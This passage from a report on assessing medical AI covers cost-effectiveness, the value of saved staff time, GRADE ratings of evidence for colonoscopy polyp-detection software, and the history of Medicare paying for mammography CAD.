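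The other cost that studies often omit is follow-up care. An AI system that finds more disease, or sends more people for tests, moves costs to departments that may already be full. Patients diagnosed earlier may also need years of monitoring. Hill and colleagues compare this with the expansion of screening, where workload often rises at once and any benefit comes later. An assessor has to include the scans, biopsies and clinic visits that follow a positive result, whether true or false. In the American mammography model, including follow-up costs favours the AI because it prevents false alarms. Software that raised more false alarms would look cheaper than it is if the study counted only the costs of the reading room.

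A reader can check for such omissions only if researchers describe what they costed. NICE helped to develop a reporting standard, CHEERS-AI, after a review found that many economic studies of medical AI had poor input data, conflicts of interest or unclear accounts of what the AI did. It keeps the 28 items of the general standard for economic studies, adds detail on AI to eight of them and introduces ten new ones. The new items include how much autonomy users have, whether the system keeps learning and how its makers developed it. Because the standard covers only reporting, a study can meet every item and still assume a price that no hospital will get, though readers can then find that price and replace it.

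### When saved time is a saving

Many AI products are meant to save staff time rather than improve health. Economic models often multiply the minutes saved by a wage and subtract the result from the cost. This is correct only if the hospital pays for fewer hours, for example by leaving a vacancy unfilled, cutting overtime or sending fewer scans to an outside company.

More often, staff use the time for something else. Demand for care is rising faster than the workforce can grow (York Health Economics Consortium, *Does saving healthcare professionals' time really save money?*), so few hospitals will want to reduce their staff. If radiologists use the time to clear a backlog, spending stays the same and patients wait less. The assessor can count the health gained from shorter waits, or use the wage as a rough value for the extra work, but doing both would count the same benefit twice. Some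 saved time has no value. Software that saves 40 seconds on each of 30 scans a day saves 20 minutes in total, but staff may not be able to use that time if it comes in short gaps between scans.

In the English screening model, the saving depends heavily on whether the unit uses the time the AI frees. For a unit that reads 50,000 scans a year, replacing the second reader frees time worth £241,500, and the AI costs £236,000. The saving on reading is therefore £5,500. It disappears if the unit fails to use just over 2% of the freed time, and the case for the AI would then rest on its health gain.

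Counting clinicians' time savings can raise the price at which an AI system remains cost-effective. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* (Choi, Seyam and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI for diagnosing heart disease, describes PROTEUS, a trial of 2,341 patients at 20 NHS hospitals. Doctors read ultrasound images of the heart under stress, with or without AI. The trial's economic study found an ICER of £6,939 per QALY before counting the price of the AI. The AI remained cost-effective at up to £35.35 per case, or up to £45.93 if clinicians' time savings were included. The researchers took the time savings from outside the trial, and these account for nearly a quarter of the higher price.

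The health gain is also uncertain. Over six months, patients in the AI group had 0.392 QALYs and the others had 0.390. The difference is equivalent to less than a day in full health, and chance could easily explain it (p = 0.818). If the true difference is zero, the AI group cost more with no health gain to justify the extra spending.

### Why return on investment is a different question

Idoko, Paudel and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, calculated when AI that detects a blockage in a major brain artery on CT scans of stroke patients would pay for itself. With a radiologist in Calgary, they estimated the minimum, likely and maximum time staff spend on each step of care, then multiplied these times by the cost per minute.

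Care cost 12,099 Canadian dollars (CAD) per patient without the AI and CAD 12,045 with it, a saving of CAD 54.65, because specialists checked the AI's reading instead of reading the scan from scratch. Developing the AI cost about CAD 30,000 and running it cost CAD 188,000 a year, for cloud computing and one engineer. The hospital would therefore need 3,992 patients to recover the first year's costs:

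(29,827 + 188,338) ÷ 54.65 ≈ 3,992

Idoko and colleagues assume 5,000 patients a year, which gives a return of 25% in the first year and 45% in later years. But 5,000 is the number of strokes in the whole province of Alberta, so a single hospital would probably lose money. Even for the province, the profit after the first year is only about CAD 85,000 a year, so hiring a second engineer for CAD 92,000 would turn it into a loss. With the least favourable time estimates, the saving is only about CAD 25 per patient, and the AI loses money every year. Idoko and colleagues also leave computing out of the development cost and value every saved minute at its full price.

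Even a secure profit would not show that the AI was worth having, because the calculation leaves out patients' health. If the health system will pay CAD 50,000 per QALY, the annual profit of CAD 85,000 is worth 1.7 QALYs. If the AI led staff to miss a few blockages and the 5,000 patients together lost more than 1.7 QALYs, or about three hours of full health each, the net monetary benefit would be negative.

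The opposite can happen at a smaller centre. With 2,000 patients a year, the AI would save CAD 109,000 in staff time and cost CAD 188,000, so a manager who looked only at the financial return would reject it. But doctors need to treat these strokes quickly, and faster detection might improve recovery. If the patients gained five QALYs in total, the loss of CAD 79,000 would amount to about CAD 16,000 per QALY, which many health systems would pay.

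Idoko and colleagues chose return on investment because data on health outcomes are often missing when a hospital first considers a product, and they recommend a full cost-effectiveness analysis once more data exist. Their method can show where the costs arise and how many patients the software needs. A manager can also use it to judge whether the hospital can afford the software, which an ICER does not show.

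### A good estimate with a wide interval

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* describes a randomised trial in Taiwan in which AI read hospital patients' electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and warned doctors about those at high risk of dying. The trial involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others, or seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

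Choi and colleagues summarise the economic analysis, which put the cost at $59,500 per death averted. This implies an extra cost of roughly $400 per patient. A warning on a screen costs little, so most of the $400 probably went on the extra tests and treatment that followed the warnings, which an analysis of software costs alone would have left out.

The 95% confidence interval for the cost per death averted ran from −$4,657 to $385,950. At the lower end the alerts apparently save money as well as lives, and at the upper end each death averted costs more than six times the best estimate. The interval is wide because the cost is divided by a small and uncertain number of deaths averted. If the alerts prevented one death per 1,000 patients instead of seven, at the same extra cost, the cost per death averted would be above $400,000.

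No country has an accepted threshold for a death averted, so the researchers derived an acceptable range of $232,638 to $398,808 from Taiwan's willingness to pay for a QALY. The best estimate of the cost per death averted is about a quarter of the lowest acceptable amount, but the probability that the alerts were cost-effective reached 95% only at a threshold of $409,321, just above the range. The researchers called the alerts likely to be cost-effective. A committee could reasonably accept that, since the most probable result is very good value, but it should know that a poor result remains possible. A larger trial could narrow the interval but would also cost money.

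Measuring survival at 90 days adds to the uncertainty, because people who survive that long may live for years or die soon afterwards. The alerts cost about $7,400 per QALY if each survivor gains eight QALYs, but $119,000 per QALY if each gains only half a QALY because they were already very ill.

*Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Thao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) modelled the use of AI on ECGs to screen for an undiagnosed weak heartbeat, using data from another randomised trial. The cost was $27,858 per QALY, according to Mayo Clinic's *Research study shows the cost-effectiveness of AI-enhanced heart failure screening*. That figure is easier to compare with other uses of the money, but it depends on a model of what happens to patients after the trial. The earlier result concerns a different question, so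 neither result can replace the other, even though both systems read ECGs.

### Objections to the QALY

All these calculations need a number for quality of life. NICE prefers to get it from a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which asks people about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Researchers convert the answers into a single value using surveys in which members of the public judge how good or bad each state of health would be.

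The most serious objection to QALYs is that they count extra years of life for less when the person living them is disabled. Suppose an AI reader finds a cancer early in two women, and each lives ten years longer. One is in full health and gains ten QALYs. The other has a disability with a questionnaire value of 0.7 and gains seven. These values also come largely from people who have never lived with the condition and may imagine it as worse than it is. Partly because of this concern, American law forbids Medicare, the public insurer for older people, from using a QALY threshold to decide what it covers.

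Defenders reply that committees judge a technology for a whole group of patients rather than choosing between individuals. That is true of most decisions, but it does not answer the objection when a treatment is mainly for disabled people. An assessor can partly address this by also reporting the years of life gained without adjusting for quality. If the technology looks worthwhile on one measure but not the other, the committee can see that the result depends on the judgment about disability.

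A second objection is that a QALY counts the same whoever gains it, although many people would give priority to the sickest. NICE responds by allowing higher prices for treatments of severe illness, taking account of unequal health between groups, and accepting £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for some treatments of very rare diseases. These adjustments meet the objection but, as described earlier, paying more for one group displaces more care for others, some of whom may also be very ill.

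QALYs can also miss small or brief benefits, which matter for tests. A false alarm may make a woman anxious for two weeks, and a questionnaire she fills in a month later will not record it. An assessor can estimate such effects directly. If the anxiety reduces her quality of life by a tenth for two weeks, she loses about 0.004 QALYs. The 49 false alarms that AI prevented in the American mammography model would then be worth about 0.19 QALYs, a small part of the 3.09 gained.

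When a benefit is hard to measure, the assessor can calculate how large it would have to be to change the decision. For the American AI to be worth its price at $100,000 per QALY, 1,000 women would together have to gain about 9.4 QALYs instead of 3.09. Reassurance and other benefits missing from the model would therefore have to be worth about twice as much as all the benefits in it. The result for the English AI would be favourable even if the missing benefits were worth nothing.

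## Grading how far the evidence can be trusted

An assessor can build a cost-effectiveness model from the results of a large trial or from one expert's guess, and the cost per QALY will look equally precise either way. A committee therefore needs to judge separately how far to trust each estimate. Many HTA bodies and guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) for this. It is a set of rules for rating the certainty of evidence, meaning how likely an estimated effect is to be close to the true one.

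### How GRADE works

Assessors rate the evidence for each outcome separately, because the same trials can provide good evidence about one and almost none about another. Each rating is one of four levels.

| Certainty | What it means |
|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very probably close to the estimate |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but could be substantially different |
| Low | The true effect may well be substantially different |
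| Very low | The true effect is probably substantially different |

Evidence from randomised trials starts with a rating of high. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without deciding who gets the technology, starts at low because the patients who got it may already have differed from the others. *Assessing certainty of evidence*, a guide from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), also starts non-randomised trials at high, but assessors will usually mark these down for bias.

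In the handbook of Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, Schünemann and Higgins list five reasons for lowering a rating:

- **Risk of bias.** The researchers ran the studies in a way that could distort the result. Radiologists who know that a scan belongs to the trial's AI group may read it more carefully, for example.
- **Inconsistency.** Similar studies give different answers and nobody can explain why.
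- **Indirectness.** The studies involved different patients, technology, comparator or outcomes from those in the committee's question.
- **Imprecision.** Too few events occurred to pin down the effect, as with interval cancers in the MASAI mammography trial.
- **Publication bias.** Companies or researchers may have left disappointing results unpublished.

Each reason can lower the rating by one or two levels, though never below very low. Evidence from randomised trials with a serious risk of bias and inconsistent results would drop from high to low. Observational evidence can also move up, for example if the effect is very large, but few AI tools have effects that large.

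Panels usually set the overall rating at the lowest rating among the outcomes critical to the decision, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* If a panel considers survival critical, strong evidence that software speeds up reading cannot make up for weak evidence about survival.

### Why an accurate test can get a low rating

A good accuracy study can provide high-certainty evidence that a system is accurate but only low-certainty evidence that it is beneficial. Suppose researchers run the prostate software on the scans of 2,000 men, all of whom have a biopsy, and the software flags 91% of the cancers. If the researchers avoided the usual biases, an assessor can be confident that the sensitivity is close to 91%.

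The same study is only indirect evidence about whether men live longer or better, and the rating for survival falls with each doubtful step in the linked evidence. Testing another 20,000 men in the same way would make the estimate of sensitivity more precise but would not change the rating for survival.

### Forty-four trials of AI in colonoscopy

Software that detects polyps during colonoscopy has been tested in far more trials than most medical AI. Polyps are small growths in the bowel, including the adenomas described earlier, and the doctor doing the examination (the endoscopist) removes them. The software analyses the live video and highlights areas that look like polyps. *Challenges with developing trustworthy, living clinical practice guidelines on artificial intelligence technologies*, by Foroutan, Sultan and colleagues, calls it the most researched use of AI in medicine.

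The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) based its position on 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports that endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it. They found advanced lesions, which are the most likely to become cancer, in 12.7% and 11.5% of patients respectively, and polyps of types that rarely or never become cancer in 34.0% and 28.8%.

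None of the trials measured cancers or deaths. The panels relied for those outcomes on a simulation by Hassan, Repici and colleagues (2025), which followed 100,000 simulated people aged 60 to 69 for ten years. The table combines the trial and simulation evidence, with the ESGE panel's certainty ratings.

| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma found, per 100 | 37 | 45 | Trials | Low |
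| Adenomas missed, per 100 | 35 | 16 | Trials | Moderate |
| Advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.12 | 0.13 | Trials | Moderate |
| Bowel cancers in ten years, per 10,000 patients | 82 | 71 | Model | Very low |
| Cancers that appear after the colonoscopy, per 10,000 | 34 | 23 | Model | Very low |
| Deaths from bowel cancer in ten years, per 10,000 | 15 | 13 | Model | Low |
| Patients who need follow-up colonoscopies, per 10,000 | – | 635 more | Model | Low |

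The software halves the share of adenomas that endoscopists miss but barely changes the number of advanced adenomas found, so most of the extra adenomas must be small. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) cites a clinical expert who said that fewer than 0.1% of polyps under 5 mm develop into cancer.

### Where the ratings come from

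Evidence from randomised trials starts with a rating of high, so the panel took two levels off the evidence that the software helps endoscopists find adenomas in more patients, probably because of bias and inconsistency. Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, the review behind NICE's guidance, that every endoscopist knew whether the software was on, and that people may work differently when they know researchers are watching. They also suspect that some results remain unpublished.

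The results vary too. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* (Maas, Rath and colleagues, 2024), endoscopists found adenomas in 38.4% of patients with the software and 37.7% without it. When Downes and colleagues pooled the trials of each product separately, the relative gain ranged from 2% to 36% across products.

The evidence on cancer is weaker because of how the model estimates cancers from adenomas. Hassan and colleagues used an observational study which found that patients were less likely to develop bowel cancer if their endoscopist found adenomas in a larger share of patients. NICE's clinical experts objected that the data predated AI, when endoscopists who found more adenomas probably did so through better technique, by seeing more of the bowel. Software cannot mark a polyp that the camera never reaches, so finding more adenomas with software may prevent fewer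 cancers than finding more through careful endoscopy.

The model could also be too pessimistic. Small polyps can take more than ten years to become cancer, so some of the benefit of removing them would fall outside the simulated period. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026), an American model estimated much larger benefits, with 7,194 fewer cancers and 2,089 fewer deaths nationally and a saving of $57 per person screened. But it assumed that the gains in detection would persist over repeated screening and prevent cancer. Neither model adds observations of the step in doubt, so having both does not raise the certainty.

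The estimate for deaths has a higher rating than the estimate for cancers, which is odd because both come from the same model. The panels were probably rating the conclusion that the software has little or no effect on deaths, which is easier to be sure of than a reduction of a particular size.

### Certainty and the strength of a recommendation

Panels that use GRADE rate each recommendation as strong or weak, separately from how certain they are about the effects (*GRADE Handbook*, Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013). The strength of a recommendation reflects how confident the panel is that the benefits outweigh the harms for nearly everyone, which depends on that certainty and also on the size of the effects, what patients value and cost.

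High-certainty evidence can lead to a weak recommendation. Several large trials might show that a dictation tool saves a doctor 20 seconds per patient, but a panel could still decide that the gain is too small to justify the trouble for many clinics. A panel can also make a strong recommendation when the evidence of benefit has low certainty. If there is very weak evidence that an AI dosing tool helps patients but good evidence that it causes dangerous overdoses, the panel can strongly recommend against it.

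A weak recommendation usually means informed people could reasonably choose either way, so the doctor should discuss the choice with the patient. It doesn't mean the panel thinks the technology is weak.

### Four verdicts

| Body | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| BMJ Rapid Recommendations panel, 2025 | Weak recommendation against routine use | Small, uncertain benefits and a burden that would affect many patients |
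| American Gastroenterological Association (AGA), 2025 | No recommendation | Very low certainty and a close balance of benefits and harms |
| ESGE, 2025 | Weak recommendation for use in screening and surveillance | Most informed patients would probably want the chance of avoiding cancer |
| NICE, 2026 | Six products usable for four years while companies collect evidence | Better detection, but an uncertain effect on cancer |

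The medical journal *The BMJ* publishes rapid guidelines with MAGIC, a foundation that specialises in assessing evidence. Their panel's guideline, *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (2025), used the same 44 trials and the same simulation as the ESGE. According to The Hospitalist, the AGA shared a review of the evidence with the BMJ panel. Shahnaz Sultan, who led the AGA's guideline, also co-wrote the BMJ one. *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (Sultan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same modelled results of 11 fewer cancers, two fewer deaths and 635 more follow-up colonoscopies per 10,000 patients. All three verdicts rest on the same body of evidence, so a hospital should not count them as three pieces of evidence.

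The panels mainly disagreed about values. For one patient, the modelled chance of avoiding cancer because of the software is 1 in 909, and the chance of needing extra follow-up is about 1 in 16, which means another bowel preparation, another procedure and some anxiety. The BMJ panel put more weight on avoiding that burden, while the ESGE majority put more weight on avoiding cancer and death. Six of the 19 voting ESGE members preferred the other choice.

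The BMJ panel's review found that patients value a lower risk of death and worry about anxiety, overdiagnosis and frequent follow-up. But Bretthauer and colleagues say the review found no relevant studies on preferences about this software, so both panels had to guess which concern would matter more to patients. A survey that gave patients the two odds and asked them to choose would be cheap and might do more to settle the disagreement than another detection trial.

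When certainty is low, the decision depends more on values. If the software prevents 11 cancers per 10,000 patients, 58 extra patients are in follow-up for each cancer prevented. If it prevents only three, about 212 are. Many people who would accept the first trade-off would refuse the second, and the evidence cannot rule out either.

The panels' procedures also differed. ESGE members could vote only for a weak recommendation in favour or a weak recommendation against, whereas the AGA was open to making no recommendation. The BMJ panel considered patients who have a colonoscopy because of symptoms, but the ESGE did not. The ESGE panel consisted of endoscopy specialists, while the BMJ's 21 members included three patients and seven methodologists. Specialists may be more inclined to favour a tool that finds more, but the ESGE barred members with financial interests in the products from voting.

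### What changed in 2026

NICE reviewed the products individually and reached its decision in March. It asked for more research on four others, either because trials had not shown that they improved detection or because they could not be costed. Nearly all the products NICE modelled looked slightly cheaper and more effective than colonoscopy without AI, but the differences were tiny, and each had only about a 50% chance of being cost-effective at £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. The committee also thought the model left out some of the cost of extra follow-up, which would make the products look better than they are.

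Medtronic, which makes one of the six products and so has an interest in the outcome, argued in NICE's *Consultation comments and responses* that its tool exceeded the threshold for a full recommendation. It pointed to AI tools for stroke that NICE had recommended for routine use. Its case is strong if the benefit that matters is better detection, but much weaker if that benefit is fewer cancers.

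Newer trials have not measured cancers either. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (2026) pooled 48 trials with 38,986 patients and found, with moderate confidence, that three products increased adenoma detection by 15% to 26%. This strengthens the evidence for an effect that was already little disputed. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested the software in 1,356 people whose endoscopists already found many adenomas. Detection was no worse with the software. It rose significantly only in an exploratory analysis of people with a positive stool test, where the gain came from tiny adenomas and led to more follow-up.

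A hospital with skilled endoscopists should therefore expect less than the average gain. The AGA plans to update its guideline as the tools improve and longer studies appear, according to its *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*. Sultan wants software that finds the polyps people struggle to see. "Right now, AI is detecting easy-to-detect lesions," she said in a press release that Patient Care Online (2025) quotes.

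### NICE's Evidence Standards Framework

GRADE rates the evidence that exists. NICE's Evidence Standards Framework, which dates from 2018, sets out in advance what evidence a digital health product should have, and asks for more as the possible harm to patients grows. The 2022 version has three tiers:

- Tier A covers products that help the service to run, such as software that schedules appointments.
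- Tier B covers products that give people health information or help them to look after themselves, such as an app for recording symptoms.
- Tier C covers products that diagnose or treat a condition or influence clinical decisions. Polyp-detection software belongs here.

Under NICE's evidence standards framework, Tier C products need studies that compare them with current care and show the benefit the company claims. Until 2022, the framework covered AI only if the algorithm stayed fixed. NICE then extended it to AI that continues to adapt, and added standards on the quality of the data behind a product and on measuring its performance over time.

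The framework guides companies and the people who buy from them, and meeting it does not lead to a NICE recommendation. NICE required regulatory approval, NHS England's check of digital products and an evidence plan before the six colonoscopy products could be used, but it did not require them to meet the framework. A hospital can still use the tiers to decide how much evidence to demand for a product that no national body has assessed. It should choose the tier by the product's effects rather than its label, because software sold as a scheduling tool can delay a cancer diagnosis if it puts patients in the wrong order.

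### Grading three common AI claims

Companies selling AI rarely have 44 trials. GRADE was designed for studies of patients, so applying it to a benchmark goes beyond its intended use, but its questions are still useful.

Suppose a company reports that its model answers 95% of the questions in a medical exam correctly. Even if the score is exact and repeatable, the test involved no patients or clinicians and no comparison with current care, so it provides no estimate of what a hospital would gain. An assessor should record that there is no evidence on patient outcomes, which is more accurate than rating the certainty of the evidence as very low.

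A retrospective test is more informative. Suppose the software flags 91% of the cancers in 5,000 stored scans, and the radiologists' original reports had flagged 84%. That could be moderate-certainty evidence of accuracy if doctors had reliably established who had cancer. The rating drops at least one level for indirectness if the claim is that radiologists using the software would find more cancers, because no radiologist saw the output. It drops another level if the company removed unreadable scans or if men without a biopsy were counted as healthy. The rating would be very low for any claim about survival.

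A before-and-after study measures results in a real service, so it can be more direct than either. Suppose a hospital installs the prostate software and the average time to diagnosis falls from 30 days to 24. The evidence starts at low because the hospital may also have hired staff or received fewer referrals. If the time fell from 30 days to 26 at a similar hospital without the software, the software probably accounts for closer to two days of the improvement than six. An assessor with no such comparison should mark the evidence down to very low.

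NAIAD, a large NHS study, recorded adenoma detection before endoscopists had the software, while they used it and after researchers withdrew it. NICE's committee could not tell whether differences in detection between the first and last periods came from endoscopists losing skill or from a different mix of patients.

### Whether GRADE is too strict for software

A developer might update its product every month, while a trial that counts cancers takes years. By the time the results appear, a hospital may be running software that the trial never tested. Downes and colleagues found that trials rarely reported which version they used, though they expect updates to improve performance more often than worsen it. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* (2026) argues that trials of cancer incidence and deaths are impractical and too expensive, so assessors should rely on simulation.

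This is partly right. A panel that waited for proof of fewer deaths would need a trial with about 550,000 patients in each group to detect a fall from 15 to 13 per 10,000, by the formula used earlier for breast screening. But detecting a fall in post-colonoscopy cancers from 34 to 23 per 10,000 would take about 37,000 in each group, a smaller total than MASAI enrolled. The 44 detection trials together had almost enough patients for one group. With a little over twice as many patients, researchers could have tested whether these cancers became less common, if they had pooled their effort and followed people for ten years. The trial would have to be larger if the true effect is smaller than the modelled one.

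Monthly updates also do not affect the main uncertainty, which is how many cancers endoscopists prevent by removing the extra small polyps that software finds. The answer is much the same whichever version found them, so a long study would remain useful for later products. Researchers could then run a shorter trial of each major version to count the polyps it finds, by size and type, and use the long study to estimate the effect on cancer. NICE's clinical experts said that one study is already collecting data on later cancers.

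A system can still be adopted when its evidence is rated low. The ESGE recommended the software on very-low-certainty evidence about cancers, and NICE allowed its use. Developers who want a higher rating without a trial are asking for more confidence than the evidence supports. Frequent changes to a system should lower confidence, because evidence about an old version is indirect evidence about a new one.

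The scheme's four levels are too few for AI. A tool with dozens of trials and a plausible way of reducing cancers can get the same "very low" rating as one with a single poor before-and-after study. An assessor should therefore report the reasons for each rating. If a committee knows that a rating is very low because no study has followed patients to see whether they develop cancer, for example, it can make such a study a condition of use.

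## Where assessment failed for diagnostic devices

Rating the evidence protects patients only if it happens before the health system starts paying, and even a careful assessment can be wrong. American insurers paid for years for software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, without good evidence that it helped radiologists in ordinary clinics. In England, NICE assessed a test for heart patients and forecast savings that a later randomised trial did not find. A third device, which interpreted babies' heart traces during labour, looked likely to prevent harm, but babies did no better with it in a trial of about 47,000 women.

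### How computer-aided detection spread

In the late 1990s and 2000s, computer-aided detection (CAD) software marked suspicious spots on mammograms for a radiologist to review. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, after promising results on selected sets of mammograms. Clinics were slow to buy it, and in 2001 radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Congress had required Medicare to cover CAD, and in 2002 Medicare increased its payment for it. By 2008 radiologists were using CAD for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

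Medicare paid an extra $17.14 per examination for CAD in 2002 and $19.13 from March 2003, according to *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003) on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. At the later rate, a clinic that used CAD for 10,000 Medicare patients a year received about $191,000, even if the software never led its radiologists to a cancer they would have missed.

Before anyone paid for CAD, an HTA body would have asked how many more cancers radiologists in ordinary clinics find with it than without it. Nobody had yet made that comparison across many clinics. FDA approval did not establish this, and a CE mark does not establish it in Europe.

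### Why the early results looked good

Many of the early studies used enriched sets of mammograms, which contain far more cancers than a screening clinic sees. For example, in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD) of interval*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases with and without CAD, including 31 from women who later had an interval cancer. Radiologists identified the cancer in 42% of readings with CAD and 32% without it. They also recalled healthy women in 24% of readings with CAD, compared with 17% without it.

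In the test set, CAD led to only about two extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. The ratio would be much worse in screening, where only about five in every 1,000 women have cancer. If CAD had the same effect on sensitivity and recalls there, radiologists would find one extra cancer for every 2,000 women screened and recall about 140 more healthy women.

Radiologists also had to look at many false marks. By the most optimistic estimates, CAD found 20% more cancers, or about one more for every 1,000 women. In the same 1,000 women, the software would place 2,000 to 4,000 marks on healthy tissue, and the radiologist would have to dismiss them all without dismissing the mark on the additional cancer. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging*, a review, gives false marks as the likely reason CAD did well in test sets but disappointed in clinics.

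In some early studies in clinics, a radiologist recorded a reading without CAD, then immediately looked at the software's marks and recorded another. Like other paired readings, this design can exaggerate the benefit, and it cannot show whether having the software always on makes radiologists search less thoroughly.

### What happened in ordinary clinics

A 2007 study covered 43 mammography facilities in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington State, seven of which had introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. Radiologists found 4.20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with CAD, compared with 4.15 before. The researchers estimated that for each extra cancer found with CAD, clinics did 15 biopsies and recalled about 157 women, close to the 140 false alarms implied by the test set. They calculated that using CAD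 nationwide would add about $550 million a year to the cost of screening.

These figures came from each facility's first months with CAD, 18 on average. Only 156 of the women screened with it had cancer, so the estimate of sensitivity was very uncertain. A later, larger analysis covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres between 1998 and 2006. According to NEJM Clinician, the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9% at the centres that introduced CAD, while sensitivity did not change.

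*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015) examined digital mammograms, which had replaced film in many clinics. A team led by the radiologist Constance Lehman compared more than 625,000 readings by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009, and used cancer registries to find the women who developed breast cancer within a year of screening.

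| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ found per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Sensitivity among the 107 radiologists who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

Ductal carcinoma in situ was the only finding that radiologists detected significantly more often with CAD. The extra detections could be a benefit or overdiagnosis. The results did not change when Lehman's team left out each radiologist's first year with CAD, so inexperience does not explain them.

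In a press release from the Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, Lehman suggested that radiologists may depend too much on CAD and ignore suspicious areas it has not marked, which could explain the last row of the table. Reader studies offer some support, since radiologists were less likely to act on a visible abnormality if CAD had left it unmarked.

### How much an observational comparison can prove

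These women were not randomly assigned to CAD, and the two groups differed. About 83% of the mammograms read with CAD were of white women, compared with 49% of those read without it. Clinics had no record of breast density, which affects how hard a mammogram is to read, for 14% of the mammograms with CAD and 40% of those without. The researchers adjusted for age, ethnicity, time since the last mammogram and several other factors. They had no data on radiologists' experience, and some radiologists may have saved CAD for difficult scans.

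Comparing the same radiologists with and without CAD removes differences in skill between radiologists, but not differences between patients. Half of these 107 radiologists used CAD for at least 93% of their mammograms, so their few readings without it may have come from a different clinic with different patients. The odds of detecting a cancer were 0.53 times as high with CAD (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97), so the true effect could be anything from a serious loss of sensitivity to almost nothing. This is weak evidence that CAD causes radiologists to miss cancers, and the published abstract concludes only that CAD does not improve accuracy.

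The evidence against a large benefit is much better. The confidence interval for the number of cancers found ran from about 16% fewer with CAD to 15% more, which excludes the 20% gain that optimists had claimed. Differences between the women could in principle have hidden a real gain, but the 2007 study avoided many of these differences by comparing the same clinics before and after they introduced CAD, and it also found almost no change in the number of cancers detected.

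A randomised trial would have been more convincing, but a payer deciding whether to spend more on CAD did not need proof of harm. If the best estimate of the health gain is zero, the net monetary benefit is negative at any price above zero.

### Why the payment lasted

Lehman's team estimated that CAD cost over $400 million a year. Diana Miglioretti, the paper's senior author, said in the same press release that this was probably too low, because it used Medicare's rate of $7 per examination and many private insurers paid about three times as much. But the paper's figures imply about 26 million screening mammograms with CAD a year, which would cost only $180 million at $7 each, so the estimate must already allow for higher private rates.

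*Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, a review, reports that Medicare spent $33.7 million on CAD fees for screening in 2008. Private insurers probably paid most of the total, so Medicare's decision to pay had consequences well beyond its own budget.

Medicare stopped paying separately for CAD in 2017, two years after Lehman's results and ten years after the first large warning. AuntMinnie's *How will 2017 coding changes affect radiology?* explains that Medicare merged the CAD payment into the mammogram fee. The new fee for a screening examination was lower than the two old fees combined but higher than the old fee for the mammogram alone, so Medicare in effect still paid part of the CAD fee.

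The official reason had little to do with the evidence. CPT Assistant's *Reporting Mammography Services* (2016), guidance on the American Medical Association's billing codes, says that radiologists now typically used CAD with mammography and that a combined code reflected the standard of care. CAD had become standard largely because insurers paid for it, and its being standard then became the reason to fold it into the basic fee. The change did at least remove the incentive to buy it, since a clinic now earned the same with or without CAD. (UCLA Health dates the end of Medicare payment to 2018, probably because new billing codes came into use then.)

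Several things make a payment like this hard to withdraw. Where the law requires coverage, officials cannot simply drop it when the evidence is disappointing. Clinics have bought the equipment and budgeted for the income, so they would lose a definite sum, while the savings would be spread over everyone who pays for insurance. Patients and doctors may see the withdrawal as a cut in care. The burden of proof also shifts from the company, which had to show that its device works, to critics, who have to show that it doesn't.

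In an article summarised by UCLA Health, the physicians Joann Elmore and Christoph Lee draw lessons from CAD for newer AI. They want Medicare to tie payment to "improved patient outcomes, not just improved technical performance in artificial settings", which would have stopped the early payments for CAD. But trials that count deaths are rarely practical for breast screening, so a payer would have to accept an earlier outcome such as interval cancers.

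### Britain compared CAD with a second radiologist

In English breast screening, CAD could replace the second reader, so one reader with CAD only had to find as many cancers as two readers. The CADET II trial, reported in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), tested this with 31,057 women at three English centres. Of every 30 women, 28 had their mammograms read both ways.

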